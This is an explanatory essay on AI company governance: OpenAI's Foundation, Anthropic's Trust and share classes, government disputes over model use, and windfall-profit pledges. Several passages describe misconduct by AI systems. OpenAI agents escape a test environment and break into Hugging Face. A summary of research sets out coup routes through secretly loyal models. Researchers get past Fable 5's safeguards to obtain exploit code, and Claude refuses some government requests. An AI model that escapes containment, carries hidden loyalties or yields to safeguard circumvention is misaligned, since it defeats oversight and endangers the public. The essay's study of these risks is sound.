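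Class F has no economic rights, so the founders don't need a large financial stake in Anthropic to stay in charge. Together they owned about 10% of the company at the listing. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that they could give away 98% and keep their say. The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board then splits into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick hostile takeover harder.

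Other employees receive Class E shares, which carry no economic rights and vote only on "certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public. The employees' votes matter because they and the founders can overrule the Trust by acting together, according to Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

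Critics had worried for years that someone could override the Trust, though they expected it to be investors. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published enough for anyone to know how. In June, Fortune (2026) described an academic comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic that preferred Anthropic's design but warned that a supermajority of its investors could terminate the arrangement. If that account and Mowshowitz's are both right, the listing gave current and former employees the power to override the Trust. They may care more about the mission than an investment fund does, but they also own a great deal of stock, and the Trust exists partly to check them.

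Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that directors need accountability and incentives to balance profit against the public interest when their decisions reach far beyond the company. It defends the founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Founder control can protect a mission from impatient shareholders, but it can also protect founders who are wrong. According to the same article, Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through special shares, resisted shareholders' proposals on children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle the issue.

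The term "Class N" means different things at the two companies. OpenAI's Class N shares give the Foundation control of the board. Anthropic's have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote except where the law requires one, and they belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The Trust elects four of seven; the founders' share decides the other three |
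| Who removes directors | The Foundation, or two thirds of shareholders (up to a third of the board a year) | The Trust removes its four; the founders have most of the votes on the other three |
| Who can amend the arrangement | The company, with the Foundation's consent and after notice to California's attorney general | The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust |
| Who can sue | Holders of 2% of the shares, over the balance; attorneys general, over the Foundation's conduct and its agreements | Holders of $2 million of shares, over the balance |

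### What happened when people used these powers

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of the OpenAI nonprofit's board voted to dismiss Altman, the most drastic step available to them. The board announced that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. The directors needed nobody's permission, and Microsoft had no vote even though it had invested billions of dollars.

After OpenAI's directors voted to remove Sam Altman, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go. Many of them were also about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company staying intact. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The nonprofit had full legal authority over the company, but it could not stop the staff, the company's most valuable asset, from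 leaving. The directors had also given the public so little explanation that outsiders had no particular reason to back them.

Kantrowitz (2023), in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*, asked soon afterwards whether people could trust Anthropic's structure. If the Trust's four directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the other founders and the staff might well object, as OpenAI's staff did, but at Anthropic they could overrule the Trust by voting. In effect, the company has given a formal vote to the kind of coalition that won at OpenAI. That could prevent a chaotic week of mass resignation threats, but the Trust would probably lose the kind of dispute in which the public would need it most, unless it could win over a good part of the staff.

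State officials had more success in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its nonprofit into a separate charity for areas such as health care and education, with no control over the business. Because the existing nonprofit held charitable assets, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the plan, and they obtained concessions that ordinary ChatGPT users and most shareholders could not have negotiated. According to Not For Private Gain, there were 20 concessions, including the Foundation's power over appointments and the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions.

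However, the result was a retreat from OpenAI's previous structure. The nonprofit lost its control over the management of the business, its claim to profits above a cap, and its right to govern artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can) once OpenAI built it. The nonprofit's own directors approved the terms unanimously, although their job was to protect its rights. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". OpenAI also argued that the new structure would let it raise capital and attract staff, and it raised $122 billion in March 2026.

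The memorandum's terms may also change. OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to loosen them if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, and an expert told Fortune that this wouldn't surprise him. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in its own Class N rights. An attorney general who disliked the change would have those three weeks to negotiate or go to court, since the notice requirement doesn't include a veto.

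In February 2024, Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, sued to undo its move toward profit. He accused the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of stealing a charity. He asked for more than $130 billion to go to the nonprofit, for Altman and Brockman to lose their positions and for OpenAI to reverse its restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that its mission hadn't changed, that his donations came with no promise to remain a nonprofit, and that he had once pushed for a for-profit company himself. Two law professors also testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which had created value for the nonprofit (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

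On 18 May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. California allows three years to bring claims about charitable trusts and two for unjust enrichment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury found that Musk had known of the conduct by 2021. It did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the original mission. Musk said he would appeal.

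OpenAI won the case, but the verdict did not settle whether it had followed its purpose. The time limit on suing also makes it harder to police a charity that changes gradually. OpenAI moved away from its original form over about a decade, and each step in such a change may look too minor to justify a lawsuit. By the time the whole change is obvious, it may be too late to challenge the early steps. Musk missed the deadline even though he was one of the richest people in the world and had firsthand knowledge of the company.

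California itself sued OpenAI in November 2026. That July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A state could make that allegation against a company with an ordinary board, but the incident does count against the Foundation's safety committee, which already had authority over how OpenAI developed its models as well as how it released them. By July, Bonta's office had also confirmed to Bracy's coalition that it was investigating OpenAI, so the promises of 2025 haven't ended the state's interest.

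Anthropic's listing tested whether investors would buy shares that gave them almost no control. Anthropic warned in its filing that they generally wouldn't be able to affect the outcome of any vote. They still bought $81.3 billion of shares, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Investors have accepted similar terms at other companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listing with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. Ritter's finding doesn't show that founder control causes good returns, because founders of very promising companies can demand more votes.

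The listing makes it harder to argue that a company must give its investors control in order to raise money. It is poor evidence that the Trust works, because investors may have admired the structure or concluded that it would never cost them much. Mowshowitz leans toward the second view of the Trust, calling it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. As of October 2026, its four trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and one seat was empty.

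### Companies that foundations have owned for decades

OpenAI's arrangement is unusual in America but less so in Denmark, where foundations control several of the largest companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the shares in Novo Nordisk, the maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic, and has about 77% of the votes. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since the nineteenth century.

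The Novo Nordisk Foundation clearly controls the company. In October 2025, the company's chair and six other directors said they would leave after failing to agree with the Foundation about the makeup of the board. The next month, shareholders elected the Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the board, and no staff revolt reversed the change. But the Foundation wanted to make the company more competitive after it had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and most of the other shareholders wanted that too.

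Foundation-owned companies also tend to last. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that such companies in Denmark survived longer than others, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. Some of this is probably selection, because a founder usually donates a company that has already succeeded. But foundation ownership may well contribute too, because a foundation can't easily sell the company when times are bad, and careful borrowing helps a company through a recession.

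For AI, though, company survival is the wrong thing to measure, because OpenAI could thrive as a business long after abandoning its mission. Many Danish foundations have the company's continued success among their aims, so their interests and the company's are usually similar. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, might have to halt its company's best product to serve its mission.

A closer American parallel is Hershey, the chocolate maker, which a charitable trust controls for the benefit of a school. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, worried about the effect on the company's hometown, persuaded a court to block the sale temporarily, and the trustees gave up. It took an outsider with the right to sue to restrain the trust that controlled the company.

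### Checking whether a public-purpose body has real power

Somebody assessing such a body, at these companies or at one that hasn't been founded yet, can check six things.

1. **Whether it can act alone.** The body should be able to replace directors or stop a release without the consent of the executives it supervises. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model directly. Anthropic's trustees have to work through directors, which takes longer, and a dangerous release might take only a day.

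2. **Whom its members answer to.** Company shares, a second seat on the company's board or a job that depends on the chief executive all make it harder to say no. It also matters who picks the next members. Under Anthropic's original design, sitting trustees elected new ones, which keeps the company from choosing its own supervisors but can produce a group that rarely hears disagreement.

3. **Who can abolish it.** The rules should say how many votes this takes, who casts them and how much warning the public gets. If the people whom the body supervises can muster the votes, it can advise them but can't restrain them for long.

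4. **What it knows.** Kolter can attend all meetings of OpenAI's company board and receives the information its directors receive. The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to staff, research and models free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if they disagree. Anthropic's trustees have a right to advance notice of certain key actions. That helps with a planned merger, but it wouldn't necessarily alert them to a worrying test result.

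5. **Who can make it act.** A body that does nothing is as useless as one that has no power. An attorney general can take OpenAI's Foundation to court for neglecting its charitable duties. Anthropic's Trust doesn't hold a former charity's assets, so a state has less obvious grounds to intervene.

6. **Whether it has ever used its power against the company's wishes.** Anthropic's Trust has appointed directors, including Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Jay Kreps, as Anthropic reported when two of the original trustees left. Appointments that the executives welcome reveal little about what would happen in a dispute. A delayed release or a rejected contract would be much better evidence.

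Executives may avoid proposing anything they expect the body to reject, so a powerful body could reject as few proposals as a powerless one. The body could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how many releases it reviewed, what conditions it imposed and when the company changed its plans as a result. Christiano similarly asks people to judge OpenAI and every other developer by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

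## Limiting who may direct the most capable systems

Even a well-designed board may not know what a colleague or a customer tells an obedient AI system to do, and sharing the money widely doesn't solve this. Suppose a country pays every citizen $20,000 a year out of AI profits. The payments last only as long as the people who control the government and its AI systems want them to. Citizens need some way to object if those people change their minds.

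People have usually resisted leaders who misuse power by refusing to cooperate. A president who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers to control the streets and officials to run the ministries, and any of them can refuse. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly were slow to carry out their orders, and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. OpenAI's staff used the same kind of power in 2023 when they threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned. If AI systems had been doing the staff's work, the board could have let the staff leave.

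Someone who directs obedient systems that can replace staff, officials and soldiers no longer needs those people's consent. They could stop the payments too.

### How a small group could use AI to take power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three routes by which a few people could use AI to seize power.

One route is for a head of state or chief executive to replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader personally. A soldier may take an oath to a constitution seriously, but an AI system has only the loyalties its developers gave it.

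Another risk is secret loyalty. Someone with access to a model's training could make it behave normally for customers and testers but secretly serve a particular person or group when it matters. The army and government ministries might then install the model themselves. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

The last is exclusive access, in which a small group keeps the most capable systems to itself and uses them for strategy, persuasion or hacking while everyone else has much weaker ones.

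All of this depends on AI being able to do the work of large numbers of officials and soldiers, and no army is close to replacing its troops. A secret loyalty would also have to escape the notice of the engineers who train and test the model, and large companies leak information. Davidson and colleagues answer that fewer people would need to know about the plot as AI takes over the research. Exclusive access looks least likely while several developers have similar capabilities, as they did at the end of 2026, and much more likely if one pulls ahead or a government merges them into a single project.

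A plot to seize power using AI may be years away, but countries have to set rules on who may command AI systems before those systems can replace soldiers. A country that waits until then will need the consent of whoever commands the systems to impose any rules.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies train models to refuse to help with a coup, check them for secret loyalties, protect them from theft and tell outsiders what the models can do. They say companies should also give several independent institutions access to their best systems. Davidson and colleagues want governments to require all this by law or through purchasing contracts, and to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. They say armies should buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should direct enough military systems to stage a coup. They advise against a single centralized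 AI project unless it is necessary to reduce some other danger.

### What each rule costs and who enforces it

The simplest rule is a published usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with a system. The developer enforces it by watching for misuse and closing accounts, and loses some customers as a result. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, was worth $200 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in that much about every 26 hours, so it could afford to lose the contract, but a smaller developer might quietly write an exception to keep one like it. Outsiders can compare successive versions of a public policy, but they can't see exceptions in private contracts or misuse on a classified network. Closing accounts also doesn't stop people who run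 open-weight models on their own computers.

A developer can also train the model itself to refuse certain requests, even from its owner. This covers employees and executives, whom a usage policy for customers doesn't reach. But the developer can retrain the model to comply, so the rule binds the owner only if outsiders can test the version the owner uses. The model will also refuse some legitimate requests, because it can't always tell a plot from a history essay about one. The rule has failed if any version complies with a forbidden request, which is easy to detect in a public model but very hard in a private copy.

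A company can require several people to approve sensitive internal uses, such as setting thousands of unrestricted copies of an AI system to work on a secret project. Its own software and security staff enforce this requirement, which delays the work. If each approver would let through one abusive request in ten and they judge independently, three of them together would let through one in a thousand. But three people whom the chief executive can fire don't judge independently, so the true figure could be close to one in ten. Approvals that take seconds, or a growing list of emergency exemptions, would be signs that the requirement is failing.

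Records make it possible to check whether a developer follows the other rules. A developer can log who gave which instructions to which system, in a form that executives can't alter, and let an outside auditor read the log. A regulator or a court has to enforce this, because a company can dismiss an auditor it hired voluntarily. OpenAI told California's governor in October 2026 that it supported mandatory annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gaps in the log and an auditor who never finds anything are both warning signs. Logging also takes away some of customers' privacy. When Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days to catch misuse of its model Fable 5, it acknowledged that the change carried real costs with customers.

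Equal access means that a legislature, its auditors and the courts get systems as good as the executive's, as soon as the executive does. If it fails, lawmakers will have to rely on the executive's own summaries to check its claims. Lawmakers can enforce equal access by refusing to fund an executive system until they have their own. It costs money, and each additional installation must be guarded against theft.

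Employees are often the first to see abuse, so the law can forbid companies from punishing those who report it. Courts and labor regulators enforce this, usually after the employee has lost the job. False accusations and leaked secrets can hurt companies. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they wouldn't sign a promise not to criticize it. California passed a law in 2025 protecting staff who report catastrophic risks from AI, but it defines those risks mainly as mass casualties and very large financial damage, so it might not cover a report that an executive had given a model a secret loyalty. It is hard to detect when these protections fail, because employees who are afraid to report abuse stay silent, as do those with nothing to report.

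A developer can break four of these rules without outsiders noticing. The rules that depend on courts or legislatures take the longest to put in place. In 2026, three disputes in the United States showed how much companies and the government could do to each other without such rules.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Department of Defense started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to Anthropic's court petition. That September, the department demanded access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all but two restrictions, The Vanguard USA reports in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It wouldn't allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. Dario Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough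 for such weapons.

The department said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly over who gets to decide how Claude is used.

In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label traditionally associated with foreign adversaries. The designation bars defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Hegseth issued two designations under different laws, and the courts disagreed about them.

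In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law defines such a risk as an adversary who might sabotage or subvert government systems. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after applying the label. That is hard to square with suspecting the company of sabotage. She also found that the department had violated the company's right to free speech.

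On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the law behind this designation is broader and covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that its intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would change the model to block work the department considered necessary and within the contract. Claude had already refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence.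 The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the majority had read "manipulate" more broadly than Congress intended.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse. Two days later, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*). Those restrictions would go well beyond the two limits Anthropic describes.

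Anthropic still sets its own terms, because neither ruling ordered it to drop either limit. The department has decided what it and its contractors use for defense work, under a purchasing law and with a court's approval. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Other federal agencies can still use Claude under the appeals court's ruling.

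According to principles OpenAI published in July, its contracts with the same department also forbid mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The department works with OpenAI anyway, so it probably objects less to the limits than to a supplier that might enforce them against the department's wishes. OpenAI was more deferential, writing that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

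The appeals court's reasoning also makes it riskier for developers to build refusals into a model, which Davidson and colleagues recommend. A department that asks only for lawful uses has no grounds to complain about a model that won't help with a coup, because a coup is unlawful. In practice, though, the executive would decide what is lawful, at least until a judge disagreed.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

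On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems against attack. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

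At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

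Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export license, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Lawfare considered the legal basis at least plausible on its face, unlike that of the supply chain label. But the letter was a large extension of the department's powers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. One rule that Commerce cited covers military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order also applied to people with no intelligence role from other countries, such as Canada.

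Anthropic argued that the danger was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could check it. The government offered less that others could check. Its export control chief, Commerce Under Secretary Kessler, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global.

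On 26 June Commerce allowed some trusted American organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing and a large amount of computing power.

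Commerce's decision was therefore final for 18 days, on the authority of a letter that no court had reviewed. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the order ended before a court had much chance to rule. Even a company that expected to win in court would have had to weigh months of litigation against a promise to cooperate. The order also showed that a subscription guarantees little to people outside the United States, since an official they can't vote for could end their access in an afternoon.

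Anthropic didn't dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a process set out in law, with clear standards and technical evidence. That request is reasonable, but a process with hearings might be too slow for a model that actually helped people attack a power grid. An emergency power that expires after a couple of weeks unless a judge renews it would mostly solve that problem.

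### Releases that waited for the government

OpenAI delayed the public launch of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that, at the administration's request, OpenAI offered the strongest version, Sol, only to customers the administration had approved. Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

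OpenAI formally made this decision, but the government's request was hard to refuse because OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and describes companies' participation as voluntary. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* reports that a White House official told CNBC in July that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models.

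A voluntary arrangement is in some ways harder to challenge than a formal ban. A company that agrees to wait has no order to challenge in court, and a customer left off the list may never learn why. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but still hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The arrangement also gives the executive branch early access to each model, which makes access unequal unless Congress and the courts get it too.

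Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers until it had made sure American systems were secure (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. There is a sensible case for securing American systems before showing anyone a tool that can break into them, but a delay also removes an auditor that doesn't answer to the White House when its findings would be most useful.

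### Whether a company should be able to refuse a government

People who side with the Pentagon object to a private firm vetoing an elected government. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, since Anthropic's seven founders and its Trust choose the company's directors. The Hindustan Times reported that when Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised the company wouldn't bend to "either business or political pressure". That promise reassures people who share his views. But many people who admire Anthropic's refusal were appalled that Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request in 2022 to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

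A company's defenders can reply that it is only declining certain work, as any contractor may. The Pentagon could still buy from OpenAI, so Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from doing anything. The veto seriously obstructs government only if every capable developer has the same limits or one developer has no rivals.

The government's best answer is that an army can plan around a supplier that refuses before signing a contract, but not around software that might refuse during an operation. This concern about reliability is fair, and a contract could address much of it. The department could hold a fixed version of the model, with its refusals tested and listed in advance, and Anthropic could agree not to change it without several months' notice. These terms would still not satisfy a department that believes a supplier should have no say at all.

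The opposite worry is that nobody checks a government's use of AI. Allowing "all lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because many laws date from a time when a shortage of staff helped protect people. American agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers. If an analyst needed an hour to read one person's records, reading everyone's would take about 330 million hours, or a full year's work for 165,000 analysts. If an AI system could do it for ten cents a person, the bill would be $33 million, and surveillance that was impossible in practice could become affordable without any change in the law.

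The government can reply that Congress should then change the law, and that a company has no business doing so through its terms of service. The company's best response is that Congress hasn't yet acted, and until it does, removing the company's limit leaves the decision solely to the executive, the body that the limit restrains. The Pentagon is also writing its own requirements. In October it issued contract language that requires suppliers to answer complaints about a model's "ideological neutrality" within 15 business days, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Kalash (2026) warns in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a government that also owned shares in its suppliers would find it even harder to regulate them credibly.

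The company's argument is stronger for now, because the company claims only the right to withhold its own product while rivals sell theirs. The argument weakens as a developer gets further ahead of its rivals. A company with the only system capable of defending a country's networks would be making public policy whenever it refused a request. Such a company would also need oversight, because a usage policy for the Pentagon does not restrain the company's founders.

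The two sides come closest to agreeing on legislation. OpenAI supports a law on the riskiest military uses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argues for including limits in the 2027 defense bill. The executive branch would still carry out such a law, often on classified networks. A ban on mass surveillance would therefore need to give judges and congressional staff with security clearances the right to read the logs of what officials had asked the systems to do.

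## Committing part of a company's profits or shares in advance

A company can obey every law on the use of its AI systems and still keep all the money it earns from them. It can instead make an advance commitment. This is a binding promise to share the gains, made before they exist and before anyone knows who will earn them. The company might promise part of its profits, limit its investors' returns, or set aside some of its shares.

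### Why the promise has to come early

Suppose ten companies are equally likely to build the AI system that dominates the world economy, and the winner would owe $200 billion under a pledge. Before the winner is known, signing costs each company $20 billion in expectation, because it has a one in ten chance of having to pay. Once everyone knows the winner, signing would cost that company the full $200 billion. The other nine would willingly sign because they would owe nothing, but their pledges would provide no money to share.

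In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) estimated how little an early promise can cost. They imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year forever, starting in 2060. They discounted at 10% a year, since money due later costs less today, and put the expected cost of signing at about $649 million. That is around 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. They multiplied by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1, the more usual method, gives about $1.1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford. But if the chance of owing the payments were 20% and they began in five years, the same promise would have an expected cost of about $670 billion.

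*The Windfall Clause* (2019), an earlier version of the proposal, therefore aimed to have the promise in effect before any company had a serious prospect of such profits. A commenter on *FHI Report*, the online forum post announcing the proposal, asked accountants about it and concluded that a company probably wouldn't have to mention such a remote obligation in its annual report.

By late 2026, committing profits or shares in advance was no longer as cheap as it had been. Several companies could still end up leading the industry, but Anthropic's share price already reflected a good chance of enormous profits.

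### The windfall clause

A windfall clause commits an AI company in advance to give away a rising share of any extremely large profits. O'Keefe and colleagues measure profits before income tax as a percentage of gross world product, so the thresholds rise as the world economy grows. Their schedule works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket. The dollar figures below assume a gross world product of $128 trillion.

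| Profits as a share of gross world product | In dollars | Rate on profits in this bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $128 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.8 trillion | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would earn $2.56 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $128 billion, $11.5 billion on the next $1.15 trillion and $256 billion on the remaining $1.28 trillion. The total is about $267.5 billion, which is 0.209% of gross world product and roughly 10% of the company's profits. Divided equally among everyone alive, it would be about $33 each.

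No company is close to that. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the state-owned oil company Saudi Aramco was the only one whose estimated profits exceeded 0.1% of gross world product. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, reached about 0.06%. Aramco earned roughly $200 billion before tax in 2024. A company with that profit in 2026 would owe 1% of the $72 billion above the threshold, or $720 million. A company earning $400 billion would owe $2.7 billion, so the world's most profitable firm would currently give away less than 1% of its profits. Anthropic would owe nothing, because its annualized revenue of about $68 billion would fall below the threshold even if all of it were profit.

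The 1% bracket requires only tiny payments, but a company that has made them for years can't easily claim later that it never meant to commit itself. They also give the organization receiving the money practice before the amounts are large. The total owed rises without sudden jumps, so a company always keeps more by earning more.

Critics doubt that any company will ever reach the 20% bracket. A company with a 25% profit margin would need about $5.1 trillion in annual revenue to do so, or 75 times Anthropic's recent annual rate. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they designed the clause for improbable, extreme scenarios and that governments should have other measures for other scenarios.

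That leaves out some futures in which AI companies are extremely rich. If six developers each earned profits equal to 0.9% of gross world product, their combined profits would be $6.9 trillion, but they would owe only about $61 billion in total because the clause's schedule applies to each company separately. A single company with the same $6.9 trillion in profits would owe more than $1.1 trillion.

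Companies might sign for several reasons besides generosity. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one, which could matter to AI companies because their researchers are expensive. They also think governments would be slower to seize or heavily tax a company that had already promised to share. The mining company Union Minière tried something similar in 1946, after making a fortune from the Belgian Congo's uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. It was worried about criticism and nationalization, so it offered the colonial government money for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

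### Whether directors can legally promise this much

Delaware lets companies give to charity, but directors must believe that a gift serves the company's interests. Courts usually defer to the directors but require gifts to be "reasonable", using the limit on corporate tax deductions for charity, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the only Delaware case on the point, the court approved a settlement that included donations to a museum. The two sides' estimates of the donations ranged from 7% to 17% of the company's net income, and the court didn't decide which was right.

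A company earning 2% of gross world product would give away slightly more than 10% of its profits, and a more successful one would give much more. A shareholder could call giving this much unreasonable.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors make it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. He later exercised them for more than $5.3 billion. The grant was probably fine in 2005, when the options could easily have ended up worthless, even though in hindsight it is absurd pay for the head of such a small company.

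This seems right for a company with a 1% chance of success. It is much less convincing for one that already expects enormous profits, because goodwill among staff and customers can't plausibly be worth $670 billion. No court has ruled on a windfall clause, so directors would take some legal risk in either case. Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt one more easily than Meta or Alphabet because they are public benefit corporations. Under China's company law, businesses must "bear social responsibilities", but O'Keefe and colleagues describe that duty as aspirational and unenforceable.

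### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

OpenAI made a different advance commitment in 2019, when it added a for-profit subsidiary. It capped how much investors could earn and committed everything above the cap to the nonprofit. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors, who were taking less risk.

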